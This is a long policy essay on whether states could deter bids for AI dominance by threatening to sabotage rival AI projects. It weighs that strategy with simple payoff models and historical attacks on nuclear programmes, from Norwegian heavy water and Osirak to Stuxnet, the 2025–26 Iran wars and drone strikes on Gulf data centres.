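Suppose an attacker loses 10 by striking and another 1,000 from retaliation if the strike fails. With a 90 per cent chance of success, it needs a prize worth more than 122 to justify the strike. At 50 per cent the prize must exceed 1,020, and at 10 per cent it must exceed 9,100. If the defender's forces can survive an attack, the chance of success falls towards zero and no realistic prize is large enough.

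The model assumes that the winner of the race to AGI dominates completely and the loser can no longer retaliate, so there is no such protection in that race. This assumption is too strong if nuclear deterrents would survive, as they probably would for the next decade or two. But a government that accepted MAIM's first premise would make the same assumption and see waiting as dangerous.

Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. A 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses alongside MAIM, stays closer to the nuclear model. It would have states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist. That threat would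 protect AI projects, including a bid for dominance, while MAIM would leave them open to attack.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation nearly certain:

- a clear trigger
- a visible attack
- a known attacker
- forces that survive the attack
- a high chance that retaliation succeeds
- weapons that are very hard to lose control of
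- a shared understanding of all this

They think that MAIM either lacks or may lack every one of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that states would sabotage a project because it threatened them, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation. It also does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because a developer that expects to lose its project has reason to hold back no matter who would sabotage it.

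Hendrycks and Khoja are right about both points, so two or three of the seven conditions do not matter. But their answer does not remove the main difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence, which is that a successful nuclear deterrent stays unused, whereas a state that relied on MAIM might have to attack repeatedly to keep a determined rival from finishing. They call this preemption, but most such attacks would be preventive.

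MAIM could help crisis stability because a state that loses a data centre can still sabotage its attacker's. If both states expect that exchange to set them back equally, neither expects to gain much by attacking first. This protection fails if one side can disable the other's project while keeping its own safe.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued that MAIM's threat is not believable. As Mazarr restates the objection, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The analysts feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger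 balance of AI terror".

Wildeford and Delaney add that a threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to weigh the risk of American domination against the risk of nuclear war, and might prefer to risk domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the lower steps of the escalation ladder don't require much resolve, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it. They expect governments to accept harsher measures as they come to understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

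Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing about small, covert attacks, and the RAND analysts are more convincing about more severe ones. Covert interference is believable, but Abecassis notes that developers watch their training closely and can restart from a saved copy, so it may not set them back much. Missile strikes on American or Chinese soil would do more damage, but a threat to launch them is much less believable. The threat of sabotage can deter a determined government only if at least one kind of attack is both believable and effective. Cyberattacks that destroy hardware might come closest, although operators could limit the damage by cutting the power.

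Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the hair-trigger danger comes from racing to superintelligence, not from MAIM. This is partly right, because a rival's sudden lead would frighten governments under any policy. But under the accounting rule, a policy is judged by what it adds. Governments that adopted MAIM would prepare attacks and leave their own projects exposed, so a false alarm would be more likely to end in sabotage. An agreed escalation ladder would make the first response more likely to be a small one. The net effect probably depends on whether the two governments had discussed the ladder before the crisis, because otherwise the target might not realise that a small attack was meant as a warning.

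The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. The RAND analysts call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better describes the pursuit of total dominance. In a crisis, the target's view would matter most. A government that was not seeking dominance would see sabotage as an unprovoked attack and might respond to it as one.

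### What a racing government must believe

Suppose racing pays 100 if it succeeds and loses 10 if rivals sabotage it, while restraint pays 20. If a government thinks the chance of successful sabotage is s, racing is worth

100 × (1 − s) − 10 × s = 100 − 110s.

This is less than 20 only if s is greater than 80/110, or about 73 per cent. The government would therefore go ahead despite a moderate risk of sabotage, and would stop only if it believed its project would probably fail.

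Rivals could also threaten damage beyond the AI project. If this raised the total loss to 100, racing would be worth 100 − 200s, and a 40 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. But losing the AI project accounts for only 10 of that loss in this example, so the other 90 would have to come from attacks on things such as power supplies, industry or armed forces. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds harm beyond the loss of the attempt itself. Punishment lowers the threshold by threatening far wider harm, but it carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

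| Loss from sabotage | Value of restraint | Chance of sabotage needed to stop racing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 73% |
| 100 | 20 | 40% |
| 10 | 50 | 45% |
| 10 | −10 | 100% |

Raising the value of restraint from 20 to 50 (third row) lowers the threshold nearly as much as threatening ten times the harm, and is less dangerous. Abecassis suggests research into combining threats with inducements, such as a promise to share AI's benefits.

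The fourth row captures another objection from the RAND analysts, who say that giving up AI development would hurt a country about as much as the attack, since it loses the programme either way. If so, even near-certain sabotage would not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would single out especially risky methods, such as intelligence recursion, and leave states free to develop AI in other ways. This is a good answer if rivals can tell the permitted methods from the forbidden ones, because a state that held back would then be better off than one that lost its programme. They add that a state which raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions. This argument supports sabotage as a means of delay and warning after deterrence has failed.

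The calculation also assumes that successful sabotage ends the bid. Abecassis doubts this, partly because in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. Abecassis had not seen even military strikes halt AI development in these games. If a project had a 30 per cent chance of recovering from sabotage and still winning, it would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 even after an attack, the same as restraint. Racing would then be at least as good as restraint, even if sabotage were certain.

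Fear of failure has the opposite effect. If the government thinks its project has an even chance of failing without any sabotage, and that failure would also mean a loss of 10, racing is worth at most 45 and the threshold falls from 73 to 45 per cent. Convincing evidence that AI is hard to control would therefore make a threat of sabotage more effective, because the government would have less to lose by stopping.

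*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than these objections and claims that MAIM cannot produce a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would change on its own. This claim is too strong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives example payoffs for the usual picture of a race. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose the side left behind can sabotage a lone racer, with a chance s of success. If the sabotage succeeds, the racer gets 0 and the saboteur gets 3, the same as if neither had raced.

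Racing alone now yields 4 × (1 − s), which is less than 3 once s passes 25 per cent, so if both governments are holding back, neither has a reason to start racing. But if one expects the other to race, holding back yields only 3s while racing yields 2, so racing remains the better choice until s reaches 67 per cent. Between 25 and 67 per cent, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each government expects of the other. The percentages are illustrative, since only the order of the payoffs is meant seriously. They suggest that moderately effective sabotage could preserve existing restraint but not end a race that has begun.

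### Telling a bid for dominance from ordinary work

Saboteurs need to know which projects to attack, and Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that they often will not. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new designs and more efficient use of data. An analyst who looked only at hardware would have missed the advance behind R1, for example. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the model for considerably less than American frontier models cost, and it surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

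American officials might also see a bid for superintelligence where there is none, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service. Arnold adds that AI work is spread over many laboratories and sites, and that a government afraid of sabotage would have reason to spread false information about its progress. Even successful spying could make matters worse, because a spy who learns of a rival's progress may also steal the means of overtaking it.

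A numerical example shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose 5 per cent of suspected projects are real bids for dominance. Warnings catch 90 per cent of the real bids and misfire on 10 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 suspected projects there would be:

| | Real bids | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 950 |
| Warning | 45 | 95 |
| No warning | 5 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or 32 per cent, are true. A government that acted on every warning would attack about two harmless projects for each real bid and would still miss five others.

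A government might act on such a warning even if it understood these odds. In the earlier example of the commitment problem, a state that expected to lose little in a war would fight once it saw a 17 per cent chance of collapse. A state loses less by sabotage than by war, so it could resort to sabotage at an even lower chance.

Better information would make warnings much more reliable. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of warnings would be true. If the government waited for a second, independent warning, about 81 per cent of double warnings would be true. But it would lose time, and it would miss 19 per cent of real bids instead of 10 per cent. The two warnings also might not be independent, because one deception could produce both.

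Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any contest over superintelligence. They expect threats of sabotage to push states towards inspection, because neither side would want to depend on spying. Abecassis finds this circular, because states would have to make the threat to obtain inspections, but would need the inspections to know when to carry it out. The only way around this might be to threaten something other than a dangerous AI project, such as unrelated property, but governments have strong reasons to resist that kind of blackmail.

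Arnold's objection does not always hold, because spies and satellites can reveal something without the target's consent. A government that spots a large new data centre, for example, could ask to inspect it. But the objection stands for advances that leave few outward signs. It is especially serious for MAIM because poor information, though dangerous under any policy, is more dangerous under one where governments are supposed to act on it.

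### Red lines and the time to respond

Even a government with good information has to decide when a rival has gone too far. Abecassis thinks intelligence recursion is a poor red line because it comes so late. Some people think recursion could happen too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, handing a little more of its research to AI each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

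Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. Delaney similarly points out that it is unclear what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the possibility still restrains Russia.

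In both examples, however, only the response is uncertain, since everyone would notice a national power cut or a jet over Poland. With recursion, it may be unclear whether the event has happened at all, and a developer can cross the line without knowing that its rivals would see it that way. Ambiguity therefore works less well for AI than these examples suggest, although talks between governments could make the line clearer over time.

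A few months may also be too little time for rivals to respond. Suppose recursion doubles a developer's capability every month, and its rivals need three months to detect it and two more to agree on a response and carry it out. By then the developer would be 32 times as capable as when it started and might be able to defend itself. Mazarr warns that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack. He expects much slower progress, which would give rivals time to act but make it harder for them to decide when they should. MAIM works best when progress is fast enough to alarm rivals but slow enough to let them respond.

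Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to detect and leave more time to respond. But states would have to give up many useful applications of AI, which would make restraint less valuable to them, so deterring them would require a higher chance of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might be necessary, and think that inspections could help to enforce them.

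### What hardening and dispersal do to the threat

Large AI projects are currently vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, weak security at most laboratories, and fragile supply chains for the best chips. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and money from research. Hendrycks and colleagues add that burying a data centre would make it slower and more expensive to build and still leave weak points for a saboteur.

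Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to become less vulnerable to sabotage. Developers could rebuild what they lost, move training elsewhere, or divide it among many sites. Dividing it can weaken the threat quickly. Suppose a saboteur has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each site, independently of the others, and one surviving site can finish the project. The saboteur's chance of stopping the project falls from 90 per cent with one site to about 35 per cent with ten.

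| Sites | Chance of disabling all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 9 | 39% |

In the first deterrence example, racing stopped only if the chance of sabotage exceeded 73 per cent. With three sites, the chance is right at that threshold, and a fourth site brings it below. If the loss from sabotage is 100, the threat deters racing with up to eight sites, but not with nine. The table exaggerates the protection that extra sites provide, because one site out of nine would train a large model slowly on its own, if at all. The table also leaves out attacks on shared weaknesses, such as the supply of chips or a flaw in software that every site runs.

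Dispersal could also make the remaining threats more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be an unstable form of deterrence. They also note that developers may eventually not need large data centres, leaving even missiles without a clear target. Hardening would thus first remove the mildest threats, which governments are most likely to carry out and least likely to go to war over.

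Hardening a project against sabotage might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent before it was complete. A government that could disable a rival's project this year but not in three years would face a version of the commitment problem, and it would see from the construction of an underground data centre how long it had. A commenter who defended MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney accepted that hardening, dispersal and secrecy would all undermine it. The commenter suggested that states could agree to keep their computing centralised, or threaten to sabotage a large underground data centre before its owner finished it. The second idea would move the red line from a dangerous use of AI to the building of a shelter, and a state might want a shelter simply because it feared attack.

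MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, but some strategists want to protect them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict, and Mazarr also favours dispersing and defending it. If Washington followed this advice, the threat that MAIM relies on would weaken even if no one had rejected MAIM. If only one side protected its industry, the result could be worse than under either policy, because that side could sabotage its rival without fearing the same in return, and sabotage would then help it to dominate.

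These changes might weaken the threat of theft less than the threat of destruction. The same commenter counted stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the thief and the leader. Theft does no visible damage, and a developer cannot undo it by rebuilding. But it leaves two states with the dangerous system instead of one, so it addresses the fear of dominance but not the fear of losing control.

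Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as an arrangement for some years, until states can move to deterrence they can verify. On that view, hardening against sabotage matters less if inspections come first. But hardening is likely to come first, because a company can begin spreading its computing across more sites on its own, while inspections need the consent of two governments that distrust each other.

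## What past sabotage of weapons programmes achieved

Governments have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942, and the results are the best available guide to what sabotage of an AI project might do. The useful questions about each case are how much delay the attack caused, what the target did next, whether fighting spread, and what would probably have happened without the attack. Delay prevents dominance only if it lasts or if something useful happens in the meantime. A more determined target or a wider war adds to W, the risk that prevention creates. The last question is the hardest to answer, because many weapons programmes fail without sabotage.

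### German heavy water

During the Second World War, German physicists needed heavy water to help sustain a chain reaction in an experimental reactor. They got it from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies believed was the main chokepoint of a German bomb programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes a series of attacks on it. British commandos tried to reach the plant in 1942 and failed. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked its equipment early in 1943, but the Germans repaired it. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs, which set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship its heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

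The Allies had to keep attacking because each success gained only months. The attacks could not start a war, since the two sides were already fighting one. Germany would almost certainly not have built a bomb anyway. By 1942 its army no longer expected one in time to affect the war, and its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies did not know this, so they sacrificed lives to stop a project that was failing. A government that had to guess at a rival's progress in AI could easily do the same.

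### Two programmes the United States left alone

The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes and decided against it both times. Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common among American officials between 1945 and 1954. Burdette and Demelash think a state is most likely to attack when it has a monopoly to defend, as the United States did until 1949. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and some Americans wanted to act before it built its own bomb.

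NSC-68, the US government's 1950 strategy review, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It judged that such an attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, would leave Soviet armies able to overrun much of Europe and Asia, and would be repugnant to many Americans. An attack timed according to American intelligence would also have come too late to prevent the first Soviet bomb. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested that bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought 1953 was the most likely date for it.

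In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that China would be more reckless than other nuclear powers. His government discussed options against China's nuclear programme including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, according to Fuhrmann. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, recounts the episode from declassified papers. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but he was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. China tested one the following month.

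Neither China nor the Soviet Union has used a nuclear weapon in war. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and within a few years the United States and China were cooperating against Moscow, which would have been much harder if the United States had bombed China in 1964. But the decision not to attack also carried risks. Soviet nuclear weapons led to the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1969 the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites. The two cases show that a feared rival's success does not have to end in disaster, but they don't show that disaster was unlikely.

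### Two reactors and two outcomes

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor France had supplied to Iraq. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not strike back. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further. For years American officials treated the raid as a model success, and in 1991 the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the pilots for making the Gulf War easier.

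Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 Belfer Center brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the expertise it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors, not to make plutonium for weapons. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by committing to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the country's main nuclear centre.

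The two sides disagree about what Iraq would have done without the raid. Cheney's praise rests on the assumption that Iraq would have kept its reactor and used it to build a bomb by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer assumes that the reactor would have stayed under inspection and that Iraq would have had no organised weapons programme, which fits the Iraqi evidence better. But Saddam might have started such a programme anyway during the long war with Iran, so the raid may not explain all of its later growth.

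The dispute turns on how much faster the target works after an attack. Suppose a programme needs R more months of work, an attack destroys S months of work, and the target then works at k times its old pace. It will finish in (R + S) / k months instead of R, so the attack gains time only if

S > (k − 1) × R.

| Months of work left | Months destroyed | Pace afterwards | Months to finish | Delay gained |
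|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 0.75 times | 40 | 16 |
| 24 | 6 | Unchanged | 30 | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 1.25 times | 24 | None |
| 24 | 6 | 1.5 times | 20 | −4 |
| 120 | 24 | 1.5 times | 96 | −24 |

In the last row, an attack destroys two years' work, but the government responds by trying harder and gets the weapon two years earlier than it would have without the attack. A programme far from completion has the most time to make up the loss in this way. If the attack discourages the government instead, even light damage can cause a long delay. A tenfold budget would not have made Iraq's programme ten times as fast, since money cannot buy experience, but in the last row working only 1.2 times as fast is enough to cancel the delay.

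In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor had not yet started up, and Syria never rebuilt it. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and did not retaliate. Few governments condemned the raid. Israel's prime minister had first asked President Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought this would be militarily easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" if he attacked a sovereign country without warning. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and the jihadist group Islamic State later held the area around the site, so without the raid it might have captured a working reactor.

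In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the contrast depends on how far a programme has advanced. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, and suppliers may be unwilling to help it again. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner, and its officials and scientists have a greater stake in continuing. States in between might either continue or give up. Braut-Hegghammer called this a plausible hypothesis, since there had been only three targeted attacks to learn from, in Norway, Iraq and Syria. The brief placed Iran among the most advanced states and warned that an attack might lead it to acquire a weapon sooner.

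### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, at higher purity, bombs. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Early news reports claimed that it had set Iran back by years.

Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), arguing that the evidence of any serious effect was circumstantial and that Stuxnet might even have helped Iran. International inspectors found that Iran's stock of low-enriched material grew from about 1,800 kilograms in November 2009 to about 3,200 a year later. Stuxnet therefore did not stop enrichment, though the stock might have grown faster without it. Iran also learned to protect its equipment better.

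Jon Lindsay reached a similar view in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), arguing that an attack like Stuxnet is so complex that it mainly suits strong states, and gives them only a marginal advantage over weaker ones. Stuxnet did not start a war, although American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks. Lindsay saw this as part of its appeal, because covert cyberattacks are most attractive when the danger of retaliation rules out open force. If so, covert sabotage is the kind of attack to expect between nuclear powers, but Stuxnet, the best-known example, gained very little time.

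### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. American intelligence had estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes, the estimate rose to between nine and twelve months, according to JNS (2026), an Israeli-focused news agency summarising a Reuters report. The midpoints of these ranges imply a delay of six months, though it could be anywhere from three to nine.

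President Trump launched a second war on 28 February 2026, partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Two months of fighting did not change the estimate, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May. Most of the later attacks hit conventional military targets, though Israel also struck significant nuclear sites. Middle East Eye (2026) described the war's damage to the nuclear programme as minimal.

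These estimates measure how long Iran would need to build a weapon once it decided to, so they do not shrink simply because time passes. An unchanged estimate after nearly a year therefore means that, as far as American intelligence could tell, Iran had neither recovered from earlier setbacks nor been set back further.

It is uncertain how much intelligence could detect, because the bombing also deprived the outside world of much of its information. Iran has not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors into any of the bombed sites. The agency's last estimate, from 13 June 2025, put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. That level is a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons, and Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has said the stock would be enough for as many as ten bombs. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium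 Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stock's present size or location. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for seventeen months.

Bombing can keep inspectors from seeing the sites it was meant to destroy, as happened with an Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

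Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. The only facility that inspectors have visited since June 2025 is the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". Iran may be using the threat as an excuse for refusing inspections, but it also has a real reason to hide the location of its uranium from governments that might bomb it.

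The fighting did spread. The first war lasted twelve days. The second killed Iran's supreme leader, led to Iranian attacks on the Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 meant to end it, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, continued strikes and an American naval blockade in early December.

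Nobody knows what Iran would have done without the bombing. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that it was not building a weapon, though it had far more highly enriched uranium than a civilian programme needed. So the attacks may have prevented a bomb, or they may have persuaded an undecided government to build one. Over fifteen years Iran's enemies climbed something like MAIM's escalation ladder, from malware to bombing to war. None of these steps made Iran give up enrichment, although it had accepted strict limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement.

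### Why the cases are not a fair sample

Governments choose which programmes to attack, so the record of past attacks is subject to a selection effect. If they attack only when they expect success and little retaliation, their record will make sabotage look more effective and less dangerous than it would be against a typical programme. Suppose there are 20 programmes, and an attack has an 80 per cent chance of success against five of them and a 20 per cent chance against the other 15. If governments attack only the five easy targets, about four out of five attacks will succeed, although attacks on all 20 would succeed only 35 per cent of the time. A frontier AI project in the United States or China would be a hard target.

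| Programme | What an attacker had to hit | What it could expect in return | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Several sites | A wider war in Asia | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | One main reactor | Little, as Iraq was fighting Iran | Attack |
| Pakistan, 1980s | One main enrichment plant | Probably a war with Pakistan | No attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | Several plants | A war that could devastate Seoul | No attack |
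| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | Possibly missile fire | Attack |
| Iran, 2025 | Several sites, some deep underground | Missile attacks | Attack |

The first five cases fit the pattern. India's prime minister approved a raid on Pakistan's single vital plant, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that this was partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 1994 the American defense secretary was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's programme, but a diplomatic bargain ended that crisis for a time. *The Begin Doctrine*, an INSS study of Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, lists among the drawbacks of attacking that a less drastic solution might have emerged later, as one did when Libya gave up its programme.

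Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Using statistical tests, they found that such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the states' foreign policy interests conflicted.

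The estimated effect of past conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 per cent range from about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is therefore very probably real, but its size is uncertain. Other researchers reran the analysis on the original data in 2020 and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation, but it does not show that the list of cases was complete. Governments keep plans for surprise attacks secret, so the list probably omits some that considered one.

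Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not deter attackers. This seems to contradict the selection effect, but both can be partly true. A government that thinks a rival's bomb would threaten its existence will accept heavy costs, as Israel and the United States did with Iran in 2025. But the study covers attacks on states without nuclear weapons, where even heavy costs fell well short of national destruction, so it offers little evidence on whether the fear of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack on China or the United States. It suggests that lesser threats, such as sanctions or a limited cyberattack in reply, might not protect an AI project from a government that saw the project as a mortal danger.

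Selection can also make sabotage look less effective than it is. Attackers pick the programmes that frighten them most, and these often belong to the most determined governments, which would have continued with or without an attack. The record also omits covert sabotage that worked so well that nobody noticed it.

Kreps and Fuhrmann studied the consequences of attacks in *Attacking the Atom*, and summarised both studies in a 2012 article, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack on Iran unlikely because it had no history of direct war with Israel. By 2025 it did, since the two countries had fired missiles at each other in 2024. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, probably had some that outsiders did not know about, and had the experts to rebuild without foreign help. The missing plant at Isfahan bears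 out their warning about unknown sites, but it is too early to judge how quickly Iran can rebuild.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but missed others because it did not know they existed or where they were. Bombing alone did not destroy the programme, even though Iraq was losing the war. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of it after Iraq's defeat.

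### Data centres in the 2026 war

Some direct evidence about computing comes from 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, which companies rent out to many customers. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours.

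Repairs have taken far longer. Within days of the attack, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that further disruption in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain operation offline. In September the company admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three groups of UAE data centres. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, at least ten months after the first attack. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups.

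In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In April, a Revolutionary Guard general published satellite images of a much larger target, OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, and said Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was threatening to punish an act unrelated to AI, which suggests that expensive data centres abroad can be used as leverage in any conflict, even if the enemy doesn't care what runs on them.

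Analysts disagree about how the attacks affected AI in the region. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal article, reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi complex and that the deal appeared to have stalled. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that Iran had failed to end the Gulf's ambitions. Both may be right, since investors can hesitate over a plan without abandoning it. The attacks did not obviously slow any frontier developer, because they hit general-purpose data centres far from where the leading companies do most of their training.

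RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings hosted American or Israeli military work. Cloud companies do not publish customer lists or say where they keep each customer's data, and they can move work between regions. A saboteur looking for one secret training run among hundreds of data centres would face the same difficulty.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI has some of the features that made Osirak and al-Kibar good targets, since it depends on scarce chips in a few huge data centres. A damaged power supply or cooling system can also take months to replace. Amazon spent months on repairs in the Gulf, although it was rebuilding in a war zone and might have worked faster elsewhere.

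A given delay would also matter more when leads are short. Epoch AI found an average Chinese lag of seven months, which would fall to one month if sabotage delayed the leader by six. Bombing in Norway delayed the German project by a few months, which hardly mattered because the project was years from success, but the same delay could change who leads in AI. It could also put the saboteur ahead, and so bring it closer to the kind of dominance that the attack was meant to prevent.

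A large developer would lose less than this if it had several sites. Suppose it has four equal data centres, loses one for a year, and its research slows in proportion to its computing power. It would lose three months of progress. Under the formula for changes of pace, it would need to speed up by a third to cancel the loss while the site was down. AI companies already spend heavily and work fast, so they may have less room to speed up than Iraq had in 1981. A government that took over the effort after an attack could still give them more money, electricity and chips, and might remove safety rules that slowed them down.

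Other differences make AI harder to sabotage than a nuclear programme. The owner of a trained model can copy its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to another site in hours or days. Iran could move its uranium before an attack but could not duplicate it. The permanent losses in Bahrain affected data that existed only there, whereas a careful developer would keep copies of its best model in more than one place. Destroying a building would then delay the next model but leave the current one in use.

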